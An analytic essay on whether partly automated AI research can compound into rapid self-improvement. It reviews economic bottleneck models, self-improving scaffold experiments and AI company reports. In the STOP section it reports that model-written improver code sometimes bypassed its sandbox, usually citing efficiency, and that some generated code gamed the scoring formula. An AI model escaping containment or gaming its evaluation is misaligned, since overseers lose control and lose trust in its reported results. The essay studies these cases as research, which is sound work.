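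A narrow research system could also build something broader than itself. Suppose a system knows only how to train neural networks and measure their errors. If it trains a better network on a large library, the network may learn about chemistry, history and much else that the original system doesn't know. The original system would be general in the third sense but not the first, and it could still start a takeoff if the improvements kept coming. Its successors might be broad just because training on varied text is a good way to make them better at research. General ability and self-improvement would then rise together, even though breadth wasn't necessary to start the process.

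## Whether partly automated research can compound

One way to measure whether an AI is "general enough" is to count the AI research tasks it can automate, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. If improvement compounds only when all of these tasks are automated, the AI has to be general at least within AI research, but if a fifth is enough, a rather narrow system might do.

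### The limit from the tasks that people still do

Research has the same sort of speed limit as Thorstad's partly accelerated algorithm. If a project takes a researcher 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the researcher can finish projects at most ten times as fast. The limit is 100 times as fast if AI does 99 days' worth, and twice as fast if it does 50.

The share that matters is AI's share of the work, which is harder to measure than its share of the output. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. By the arithmetic above, an AI that took over only half of the work could bring up to a twofold gain.

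The limit also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Suppose nine members of a team of ten only write code, and the tenth spends all their time judging results. Even instant coding would not speed up the team unless some of the nine could learn to judge results.

But a laboratory with free coding would probably change how it works. A researcher might have AI build and test all fifty candidate designs instead of spending a day deciding which to test. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the 100-day project. The higher $\sigma$ is, the more easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another.

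Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research this way. If AI does a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and $\sigma$ is below 1, even infinitely fast AI can speed up research by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

| Automation share | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
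| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

At $\sigma=1$ there is no ceiling. Tadepalli's central value for $\sigma$ is 0.61, which comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. At an automation share of 90 percent, the ceiling ranges from 10 to more than 700,000 across those values, so it is very uncertain even when the share is known exactly.

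### Adding up the feedback from each sector

Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for how much research AI has to do before progress feeds on itself. They divide research into sectors, such as software and computer hardware, whose advances help one another. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than any exponential, if

$$\sum_i\frac{f_i}{\beta_i}>1.$$

Here $f_i$ is the automation share in sector $i$, and $\beta_i$ measures how quickly research in that sector gets harder. To keep technology doubling at the same pace, researchers have to multiply their effort by $2^{\beta_i}$ with each doubling. Davidson and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 1 for software, so each doubling takes twice the effort of the last. For hardware they use 0.2, which fits the history of Moore's law, so each doubling takes about 15 percent more effort than the last.

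To see where the formula comes from, follow one improvement in hardware. Chips become twice as good, so the same number of chips supplies twice as much AI labour. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, twice the AI labour raises total research effort by a fifth of a doubling, or 15 percent. That is exactly the extra effort the next doubling of chips requires. In the formula,

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2}=1,$$

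so anything above 20 percent automation of hardware research is enough for explosive growth.

For software research alone, the sum is $f/1$, which reaches the boundary of 1 only if AI does all the research. Progress then continues at a steady exponential rate. If AI does the same share of both software and hardware research, the sum is $f/1+f/0.2=6f$, so the threshold is one-sixth, or about 17 percent. If AI does the same share in every sector of the economy, the threshold falls to about 13 percent. This further drop is small because hardware already contributes $5f$ to the sum, and all the sectors other than software and hardware together add less than $2f$.

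In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The software and hardware terms alone add up to $1+0.05/0.2=1.25$, which is past the boundary.

The software result is very sensitive to $\beta$. Tadepalli collects published estimates of the returns to software research, which correspond to $1/\beta$ here. A central estimate for language models is 1.89, which would lower the threshold for software research alone to 53 percent. One for computer vision is 1.2, which would put the threshold at 83 percent. One for chess programs is 0.83, and at that value even full automation would not be enough.

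The hardware threshold is low because the returns to chip research have historically been so high, not because AI is especially good at designing chips. The threshold determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon, because the hardware loop is slow.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software feedback loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65 percent, and the chip production loop about 80 percent. These odds rest on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for the formula. A review by Trammell and Korinek reaches a similar view of the economy as a whole. They find that automating research alone might not transform growth, but that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise the growth rate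 dramatically.

### What the low thresholds assume

A threshold of 20 percent seems hard to reconcile with the 100-day project. If AI did 20 of those days' work instantly, research would go only 1.25 times as fast, and feedback would not speed it up further.

The low thresholds depend on the assumption that tasks can partly substitute for one another, with $\sigma$ equal to 1. Under this assumption, research still needs people, but more AI labour can always make up for having fewer of them. Each doubling of AI labour speeds up research by the same percentage. At an automation share of 20 percent, a thousand times as much AI labour makes research about 4 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 16 times as fast. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 instead, research at the same share can never become more than about 1.6 times as fast, however much AI labour is added.

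In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. He assumes that tasks are complements, so $\sigma$ is below 1. A small improvement in AI then speeds up research in proportion to AI's share of the budget. If AI accounts for a tenth of spending, making it 1 percent better speeds up research by 0.1 percent.

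But the better AI gets at a fixed set of tasks, the less the laboratory has to spend on them. Take $\sigma=0.5$ and suppose that AI does half of the tasks, at first for the same cost as people, so that half of the budget goes to AI. If AI becomes 100 times as cost-effective, research speeds up 3.3 times, and AI's share of the budget falls to 9 percent. If AI becomes another 100 times as cost-effective, research speeds up by only another 19 percent, and the share falls to 1 percent.

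At that point, applying AI to more tasks helps much more. If the laboratory had kept the first hundredfold improvement and extended AI from half of the tasks to three-quarters, research would have become almost three times as fast again. Once AI is very good at what it does, most of the remaining gain comes from doing more kinds of work, which is a reason to care about generality that doesn't depend on any claim about understanding or insight.

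When $\sigma$ is 1, by contrast, AI's share of the budget stays constant as AI gets cheaper, so Davidson and colleagues can use a constant $f$ in their formula. Companies could test this in their own accounts. If AI's share of research spending falls as AI gets cheaper, while laboratories automate no new tasks, then tasks are complements and the low thresholds are wrong.

### When the slowest task governs

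Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that as machines make goods cheaper, services that machines can't speed up become relatively expensive and take a larger share of spending. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which in AI research would be whatever work people still have to do.

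Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested this against economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if it had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines it already used. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, and comparatively little from improving the machines on tasks that were already automated.

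That is good evidence that breadth matters, though the number is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". With a lower $\sigma$ of 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent. The computer industry is closer to AI research than most businesses are, and a freeze there in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth by at least 20 percent. That is much less than in the other industries they froze at that date.

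Jones and Tonetti's main estimate uses a $\sigma$ of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. If AI did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise only about 3.6 times. Tadepalli's formula gives 72 times for the same numbers. The results differ by a factor of 20 because Jones and Tonetti leave the effort on each remaining task unchanged, while Tadepalli moves everyone onto the remaining 5 percent, which puts 20 times as many people on each task. A real laboratory's gain would presumably fall between these figures.

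In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do 5 percent of the tasks, long-run growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If AI can do every task by some date, growth explodes. In the fastest version, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the model's income becomes infinite around 2060, and the explosion comes only when AI takes over the last weak links, the tasks that still hold back output. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth won't accelerate until AI has removed "the vast majority" of weak links.

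These dates are for an economy that includes nursing, electrical work and kindergarten teaching. A laboratory can improve AI without automating any of those, so the dates are little help in predicting when AI research might accelerate. The reasoning about weak links still applies to AI research, but the only weak links that matter there are research tasks.

### A remainder that keeps shrinking

AI's share of the work might also keep rising past 95 percent towards 100 percent without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti found examples of this in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't. Davidson and colleagues rely on this case in their reply to the bottleneck argument. They accept that tasks may be complements, but maintain that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

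Tadepalli works out how fast that is. His model never lets AI do every task, yet AI progress can still explode, provided that

$$\lambda\eta>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\mu>(1-\sigma)\beta.$$

As in the one-sector growth equation, $\lambda$ measures how well research effort works in parallel, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the technology improves by 1 percent, AI does $\eta$ percent more research with the same computing power, and people's share of the tasks shrinks by $\mu$ percent.

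The second inequality concerns coverage. In the strictest case, $\sigma=0$. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, each doubling of the technology takes twice the effort of the last. If people's share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent over two doublings, the ceiling on research speed rises from 10 times to 20 to 40, exactly matching the growing difficulty. If the share falls faster, the ceiling rises faster than the difficulty. With $\sigma=0.5$, the share has to fall by only about 29 percent per doubling for the ceiling to keep up.

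The first inequality must also hold, because if AI can do more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the laboratory only spreads the same computing power across more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how fast people's share of the work is falling by using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more computing power.

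On his central figures, people's share is shrinking about 3.45 times as fast as the second inequality requires. That inequality would still hold with Jones and Tonetti's $\sigma$ of 0.3, which gives a ratio of 1.9, and even with no substitution at all, which gives 1.35. The first inequality holds only narrowly, with a ratio of 1.07. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both inequalities held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Only efficiency fell short in another 37 percent, and only coverage did in 7 percent.

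Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the view that lack of generality is the main thing holding AI back. In this model, the more likely obstacle is how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

The model may overstate how easily AI can cover the work, because it assumes that an AI with a given horizon can do every shorter task and none that are longer. An AI that can complete a week-long programming task may be unable to make a ten-minute decision about which project should get the next year's computing budget. If such decisions are common, a longer horizon will remove less of the human work than Tadepalli calculates.

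In the model, the whole research staff also concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. When people do only 0.1 percent of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 1,000 times as much human effort as it did at the start, and all of that effort counts as useful. This is plausible if the remaining work is reading thousands of experimental reports, but much less so if it is one person's decision, which a thousand people can't make a thousand times as fast.

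### Where coverage has to be complete

If research tasks can't easily substitute for one another and people keep doing a fixed share of the work, even 1 percent, the acceleration would eventually stop. With $\sigma=0$, a 1 percent share would stop it only as research approached 100 times its original speed, and by then a great deal would already have changed. Someone worried about the next decade may therefore care more about how high the limit is than whether it exists.

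Complete coverage would also be necessary if software were the only feedback loop and $\beta$ were about 1, because any unautomated task would then pull the sum below the boundary. It would not be necessary if people's share kept shrinking fast enough, or if hardware research were part of the loop and tasks substituted for one another as easily as Davidson and colleagues assume in their basic formula.

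A company could cover its research with many specialised systems instead of a single AI that can do everything, much as it now does with specialised staff, as long as something can divide up the work and combine the results. These systems could also cover AI research without covering every other kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration plausible, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics, while a lack of data holds it back in other practical work.

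Even complete coverage of research tasks might not be enough if computing power is the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. If the laboratory has AI make more chips to overcome this, the AI must also build and run factories, which requires a much broader range of abilities than research alone.

How long these bottlenecks last depends on the pace of automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will take over most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. If the last tenth of the work is automated soon after the rest, the tenfold limit may not last long enough to matter, but if that takes twenty years, the last tenth could determine the speed of AI progress for most of that time.

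## Experiments with programs that improve their own code

The models of partly automated research assume that better AI makes further improvements easier to find. Since 2023, researchers have tested this on a small scale with language models. In most of their experiments, the model rewrites its own scaffold, the code around it. In a few, it improves methods for training models.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

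An early experiment of this kind used a short program called an improver. An improver takes any other program, asks a language model for better versions, tests them and returns the best. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran the improver on its own code. If $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model and $\hat u$ is the test, then

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L).$$

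In each round, the improver works on its own code. The test measures how well sample programs perform after the improver has worked on them. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the test and the first improver, and the language model stayed the same throughout.

In the puzzle given to the sample programs, they had to label strings of ten bits by whether an unknown subset of the bits contained an odd number of 1s. They were given labeled examples, but some of the labels were wrong. Average scores on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 percent or more.

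After four rounds, one of GPT-4's better improvers also beat the original on five other kinds of problem. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem about where to place facilities.

GPT-3.5 started with a slightly higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent to 61, so its difficulty was in rewriting the improver rather than solving the puzzle. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but it often wrote code that was too simple or didn't work. One strategy replaced random bits of text, which did little harm to short programs but damaged the improver, which was longer. Some of its other improvers returned every program unchanged, which ended the process.

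The same code improved itself with GPT-4 and made itself worse with two weaker models, but this doesn't establish a threshold in model ability. Zelikman and colleagues compared only these three models, on one kind of puzzle, for a few rounds. GPT-4 was better than the others in many ways at once, and they tested no models of intermediate ability to see whether the change from loss to gain was sudden.

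Gradual improvement in programming skill can look sudden, because one bad line may stop a whole program. A model that gets each line right 95 percent of the time will write a working 40-line program about 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per line, it will succeed about 67 percent of the time.

The losses also depended on the procedure, which did not ensure that a new improver was better than the old one. If the procedure had gone back to the old version whenever the new one did worse on fresh puzzles, GPT-3.5's results would probably have stalled instead of declining.

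The experiment therefore supports the first premise of the critical-mass argument, that below some level of skill a program's changes to itself run out or harm it. It is much weaker evidence for the second premise, that gains above that level make further gains easier, because a compiler run on its own code also gets better for a few rounds, as GPT-4's improver did.

As with EURISKO, the scoring needed care. In an early version, some generated code returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring formula gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. Zelikman and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise the first improver 10,000 times. In 0.42 percent of the revisions, the new code appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Where the output included an explanation for this, the stated reason was usually efficiency.

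### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil everything after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), keeps an archive of earlier versions. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on tests instead of proofs. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
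2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. If the new agent can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
4. Otherwise, the new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Later agents could, for example, edit individual lines, or make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

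The language model, the tests and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Has the first agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
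| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made every change, it could produce agents that programmed better than it did, but those agents never wrote their own successors. This version still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench before its progress slowed. The other 11 points are probably the best evidence in these experiments that gains in programming skill help a program find further gains. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap on that test is unlikely to be due to chance.

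In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with about 33 percent when the first agent made every change.

The archive mattered even more than self-improvement. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because each bad change made the next good change harder to find. Some of the best agents descended from agents that had scored worse than their own parents.

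These results don't show that the improvements compound. Feedback can help without being strong enough to sustain growth, just as a subcritical pile multiplies neutrons from an outside source but can't sustain a chain reaction. The number of agents doesn't show compounding either, because the system makes one per round regardless of how good they are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

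They also put different language models into the first and best scaffolds from the SWE-bench run:

| Language model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

In the first scaffold, a newer Claude model did no better than the old one, so the scaffold seems to have limited both. In the best scaffold, the newer model scored almost 10 points higher, so performance was by then limited partly by the model.

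The scaffold from the Polyglot run transferred less well. It had more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model the agents used for those tests, but it added only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its features may have made up for weaknesses the Claude models did not have.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on programming tests will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with those of their best descendants. For the scores that guided the Darwin machine, the correlation (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship) was only 0.29 on a 60-task sample from SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

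A high-scoring agent may therefore be a poor ancestor. The Huxley machine judges an agent by the whole family descended from it:

$$\text{estimated potential}=\frac{\text{tasks the family passed}}{\text{tasks the family passed}+\text{tasks it failed}}.$$

The family includes the agent itself. The system usually picks parents with high estimates but sometimes tries others. Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's estimate predicted the score of its best descendant. To make the test fair, they left out the results most directly tied to that descendant. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a program with access to the true potential of every agent could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. One assumption is that finding proofs uses no resources.

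With the same first agent and the same number of tests, the Huxley machine reached 56.7 percent on the 60 tasks and the Darwin machine reached 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing was clearer, as the Huxley machine used less than half as many processor hours. A third system, SICA, reached 50 percent but then could make no further changes because its requests had become too long for the language model to process.

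As before, only the agents' code could change, while the language models stayed fixed. GPT-5 wrote the changes, and GPT-5-mini took the tests.

In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, with ten times as many tests, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The gain of 8 points is about half that of the short run, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But the longer run started with a better agent, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

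Some of the gain may have been specific to the benchmark. On 207 tasks that the system had not used during its search, the best agent scored 40.1 percent, up from 34.8 for the first agent. SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, scored 39.6 percent with the same language model, which is one task fewer than the best agent.

The Huxley machine's measure of potential estimates only how well an agent's descendants will do on programming tests, not how quickly they will find further improvements. A family of agents that stopped improving at 60 percent could still rank above one that had reached 50 percent and was improving faster each round.

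### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Later systems let programs change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can even edit the procedure that makes the changes. But the tests stayed fixed in Hyperagents, as they did in the Darwin and Huxley machines.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves some of its judges along with the programs they judge. The system divides each run into periods and keeps the judge the same within each period while it develops possible replacements. At the end of a period, a replacement takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples, such as software patches that people accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because they are no longer comparable with new ones.

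In the main experiment, the programs worked on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Automatic tests checked their code, and an evolving reviewer graded it as well. The language model was GPT-6 Astra, which did not change. Iacob and colleagues compared the result with a Huxley-style search that had no evolving reviewer. Both searches ran the programmer at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks. These are the scores on tasks that neither search had used:

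| Reasoning effort | Basic scaffold | Scaffold from fixed tests | Scaffold from evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches were about equal at first, but the one with fixed tests then levelled off while the one with the evolving reviewer kept improving. The fixed tests were evidently holding back the first search, because a better scaffold was possible with the same model.

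But how much the scaffold helped depended on the model's effort setting. At low effort, the best scaffold scored 13 points higher than the basic one, and at high effort it scored less than 3 points higher. Raising the effort in the basic scaffold had almost the same effect as the whole search. A good scaffold may partly work by getting a model to do what it would otherwise do by thinking for longer.

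Results were less clear when no automatic test could check the programs' work. Iacob and colleagues had programs write scientific papers and AI reviewers judge them. The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8 percent with fixed reviewers to 40.5 percent with evolving ones. No human reviewed the papers, and one of the four AI reviewers accepted 5 percent of the best writing program's papers while another accepted 86 percent.

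An earlier reviewer accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The system corrected much of this bias by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting papers that their predecessor had wrongly favoured, but this made the later reviewers less accurate overall.

The best program averaged 4.33 points out of 7 on Olympiad-level math proofs, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of the three graders had evolved in the same run as the program. Without that grader, the program had no real advantage, averaging 4.03 against 4.08.

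The judges evolved, but they were chosen using fixed examples, which for papers and proofs came from human decisions. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such examples alone may limit how good the judges can get. If a judge became better than the people who made the examples, some of its correct decisions would count as mistakes.

### AlphaEvolve

A scaffold can improve only so much if its language model never changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that has helped improve the training of the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives the system instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes, and the system builds on the versions with the best scores.

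AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened total training time by 1 percent. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that 5 percent.

Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with a better way of scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and with simplifying a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. The system cut the time needed to optimise such operations from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, which might matter more in the long run than a single 1 percent saving.

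This is a feedback loop, but probably a weak one. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1 percent for each new generation of Gemini, training would take about 10 percent less time after ten generations than it otherwise would have. For the savings to grow from one generation to the next, faster training would have to make Gemini noticeably better at finding the next saving, and 1 percent more training is unlikely to do that. Each cycle also takes as long as people need to train and release a new model.

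AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score. It can contribute to AI research without expertise in the whole field, which counts against the idea that only a general system can improve its own foundations. But its suggested code changes come from Gemini, a model with very broad training, so AlphaEvolve is not a clear example of a narrow system.

### Automated training experiments

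In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent run experiments on how to train a small language model, a setup he called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, in each experiment the agent changed the training code and trained the model, typically for five minutes. It kept the change if the model predicted new text better. Otherwise it restored the old code. In one night, the agent ran 126 experiments and reduced the prediction error by about 3 percent.

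In a two-day run, the system tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent was improving a different and much smaller model, not itself. The small model never took over the research, however good it became, so the feedback in this experiment was zero. The loop would close if the same agent found changes that improved the training of its own successor.

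Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to have groups of agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones. He acknowledges that this will be much more complex at scale, since his agent had only 630 lines of code to deal with. The value of such a loop will depend heavily on how many of the ideas still work in larger models.

Some critics replied that AI laboratories had been doing much the same for years with AutoML, a set of methods for tuning models automatically. Kahn notes that AutoML tends to try changes at random or by simulated evolution, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers and come up with hypotheses. Karpathy called one older method "totally useless by comparison". His agent may well be better at choosing experiments, but a direct comparison with the same computing budget would be stronger evidence than his description.

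Some other systems change a model's weights directly. GENOME (2026) breeds and selects small sets of weights that plug into a language model, according to the preprint on introspection by Zhang and colleagues. Changing the weights removes one limit of the scaffold experiments, but the system still needs a reliable way to tell which changes to keep.

### Model collapse

A model trained on another model's output can also get worse by losing variety, which is known as model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for this.

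Collapse can happen even if every model copies its training data as faithfully as possible. Suppose a certain rare word appears in only one of a million sentences. A model trains on them and writes a million new sentences, using each word as often, on average, as it appeared in the original. The rare word has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the new sentences. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained only on those sentences, cannot learn it. After ten generations, there is about an 84 percent chance that the word has disappeared.

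This is a chain reaction with a multiplication factor of exactly 1. On average, each use of the word leads to one use in the next generation, but chance eventually ends the chain permanently.

Keeping the original data prevents this loss. If every generation trains on the original million sentences as well as the new ones, the rare word is always there to learn. The models may still not improve, because the new sentences can contain errors, but the losses no longer build up in the same way. The archive in the Darwin machine works similarly, since a bad generation does not destroy the good ones before it.

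The word "collapse" can also refer to milder problems. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) on tiny shares of machine-made text, where "collapse" means that adding more data no longer improves the model. Such a model has not necessarily got worse, so this finding is compatible with the benefit of keeping the original data.

Even a very capable model would lose rare words if it trained only on its own unfiltered output. A checker can add new information, for example by confirming which of the model's proofs are correct, so training only on those proofs is quite different from training on everything the model writes.

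### Generality, the fixed model or the tests

The fixed language model partly limited how much the programs could improve. When Zelikman and colleagues changed only the model, gains turned into losses. The Darwin machine's best scaffold also did better with a newer model, without any further search. But the model was not always the main obstacle, since the first scaffold in that experiment did no better with the newer model.

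There is at least as much evidence that the tests limited progress. Iacob and colleagues got further improvement from the same model by adding a better judge. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which language models often lowered their scores when they revised their own reasoning without outside feedback. Gains from Self-Refine, a system in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, levelled off after a few rounds.

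Good tests also took a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for a safety tool. The researchers typically began with a small run, then had to work out why its results on new data were worse than the scores AlphaEvolve had been optimising. A count of the changes the AI made by itself does not include this work.

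A lack of generality could also have been a limit, but none of these experiments isolates it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both attempt tasks in almost any subject, and they differed most obviously in how well they did them. All the scaffolds ran on broadly trained models, even when the test covered only programming. A better experiment would compare two models with equal programming skill, one trained on all sorts of text and the other almost entirely on code. Researchers could give both the same scaffold, tests and computing budget, and see which one kept improving its scaffold for longer.

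## Evidence from AI companies about AI-assisted AI research

AI companies go further than these experiments by using each language model to help build the next. If improvements fade out below a threshold and compound above it, the shift from fading to compounding should eventually appear in these companies' records. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

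### What Anthropic reports about its own work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures come from *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Anthropic's in-house institute.

Both figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If code and all other research work matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other ($\sigma=1$), eight times as much code multiplies research output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, even if nothing else speeds up. Kwa gets more than a doubling from every standard model, provided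 a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a big assumption when code has become so easy to produce, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists basic facts that Anthropic should supply, such as what the survey asked and how long people spent answering. METR had already criticised the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about risk.

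According to Anthropic, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could complete 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. These three models alone don't show acceleration, since task length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second. Task length also measures what a model can do, not how much faster research goes. A model that can do 12 hours of programming saves little time if the researchers are waiting for a training run to finish.

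Some of Anthropic's other tests are closer to research. In one, Claude has to speed up a small model's training code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

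Anthropic says that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. To test its judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models improved, but the first set overstates how well they would do on ordinary decisions because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

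### Choosing experiments

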